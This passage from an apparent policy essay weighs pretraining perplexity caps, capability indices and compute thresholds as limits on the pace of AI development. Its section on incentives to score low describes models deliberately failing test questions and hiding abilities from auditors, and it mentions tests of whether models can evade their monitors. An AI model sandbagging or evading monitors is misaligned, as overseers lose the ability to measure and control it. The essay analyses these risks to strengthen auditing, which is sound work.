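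Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones, which continued to improve faster than the old trend. Including recent internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to dprkay, a jump combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. Starting the new trend ten weeks after the first version of Mythos gives 1.69. dprkay thinks the pace has only recently doubled and was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

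The same scores thus give 1.9 when the fitted trend has a single bend and 1.63 when it has a jump and a bend. Neither figure reaches 2, but 1.9 is close enough that noise could explain the difference. A rule about the rate of progress should therefore specify in advance which curve to fit, which models to include and which period to use as the baseline. Otherwise, whether a company has crossed its threshold can depend on a trend line chosen after the scores are in.

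dprkay also mentions a more basic problem, which is that index scores may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. Hiring is another possible cause of the acceleration. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes named it as the biggest factor or one of the two biggest.

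### Pretraining loss as a limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Perplexity is calculated from the loss in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens.

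Loss avoids much of the trouble of combining metrics, because it is a single metric with a single unit. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has also remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Choosing the text still involves a weighting, since a developer can measure loss on code, web pages or any other text. Loss figures from different companies are comparable only if they use the same text and units, so a shared limit would need a shared test set.

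Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but argues that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind Kaplan's argument.

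| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnet models, on Anthropic's own scale | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of capability, but a high loss doesn't rule out greater capability. A safety limit needs the opposite guarantee, that a model's capability is below a certain level.

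He treats the AECI as the better measure of capability. That is reasonable for tasks with checkable answers, which reinforcement learning improves most and which most benchmarks contain. GPT-4.5 may have been closer to o3, or ahead of it, in abilities that benchmarks cover less well. But reasoning models' gains in programming and mathematics are real, and programming is directly relevant to automated AI research, so a limit that excludes those gains leaves out a large part of the danger it is meant to control.

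Ivanov estimated the size of that part in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted their ECI as a linear function of release date and the logarithm of the base model's perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The open-weight frontier rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so a perplexity cap would leave 52% of that pace. Measuring perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other data made little difference, which answers the objection that OpenAI's curve might mostly reflect a growing emphasis on code.

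Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress if the result applies to closed frontier models, which he is unsure about. The models in his data also come from a period without a cap, when developers had good reason to improve pretraining. Under a cap, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and the pace of progress at a fixed loss would probably rise.

### The AI Futures analysis

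The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports the loss limit despite these problems. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a simple version in which companies train no models with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They think it would be good but not as good as other ways to slow down. Existing pretrained models may already be strong enough that further post-training could turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit.

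Larsen and colleagues also worry about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. A company under a loss limit can go on discovering better algorithms without training a large model with them. If it later breaks the agreement, or the limit is relaxed, it can quickly catch up with the original trend. Someone might also leak or steal the discoveries in the meantime. They would therefore prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well. They note that nearly every way of slowing AI creates some overhang, and that a temporary delay is harmful on balance only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good.

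Larsen and colleagues argue for adopting an incomplete limit because companies could extend it later. This argument depends on a first agreement making a second one easier. They think it probably would, but accept that a weak standard could also crowd out better ones.

Kaplan proposes combining three measures: a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI; direct tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them; and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would verify the results on models that outsiders can't use. The measures have no common unit, but they don't need one if each has its own limit and crossing any limit triggers a response. Averaging them would bring back the problem of the ten domains, since a company could offset a model's skill at evading monitors with slower AI research.

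### Incentives to score low

Developers normally want high benchmark scores, and much of the work on evaluation tries to prevent them from exaggerating. A limit on an index gives them a reason to score low instead. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, although it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this immediately, but subtler changes, such as splitting text into tokens differently or training a model to predict several tokens at once, are harder to judge because they could have legitimate purposes.

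A developer can also raise or lower a model's score on a fitted index by choosing which results to publish. In the earlier example with six benchmark results, publishing only the worst four would lower the estimated ability from 150 to about 149. Deliberate mistakes have a larger effect when the model scores near the top of a benchmark. With a slope of 0.2, reducing a score from 97% to 93% lowers the implied ability by 4.4 ECI points, nearly three months of progress at the pace since GPT-5. On a small test, four extra errors in a hundred questions would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Results from other benchmarks would dilute the effect, unless the developer did the same on all of them.

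Saturation can have a similar effect without any cheating. Bot Mutiny reports METR's caution that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. An index that relies on such benchmarks may show a new model just below a limit that the model has actually passed.

Because low scores offset high ones, a developer could also stay under a limit by training ten models, each perfect in one of the ten domains and useless in the rest, and placing them behind a single interface. Each model would have an index of 0.1, but the combined system would be perfect in all ten domains. A limit therefore has to apply to the system that people use, including its tools and the other models it can call. It also has to apply before release, because a model can help with research inside a company for months before the public hears of it.

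Auditors can make low scores harder to fake. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and train the model further to bring out abilities the company may have hidden. If a short round of training raises a score by far more than it does for comparable models, the original score was probably too low. Keeping test questions secret helps less against faked low scores than against inflated ones, because a model can deliberately fail questions it has never seen.

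### What the law would need from an index

Existing laws mostly rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Compute is measured on a ratio scale, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, which no index allows. But the capability achievable with a given amount of compute keeps rising. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations. If that figure covers all stages of training, these models fall below California's threshold.

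An index could correct for this, and the European law allows one because regulators may also consider benchmarks and evaluations when they classify a model. The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Applying that definition only requires ranking models, so even an ordinal index could support it. However, the bar rises with every new frontier model, so it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of danger. California's law takes the hazard-specific approach. It requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and it defines such risks in terms of particular dangers, including cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and help with weapons of mass destruction.

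A legal limit on the ECI would need a fixed edition of the index, because a company can't comply with a limit if its model's score may change after release, as GPT-6 Astra's did. The regulator would have to freeze the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, and replace saturated benchmarks without moving the limit.

The law would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty. Suppose the limit is an ECI of 180 and scores have a standard error of 2 points. If only the estimate counts, a model with a true ability of 182 has a 16% chance of passing. If the upper end of the 90% interval has to be below 180, that chance falls to 0.4%, but a model with a true ability of 176 would fail 36% of the time.
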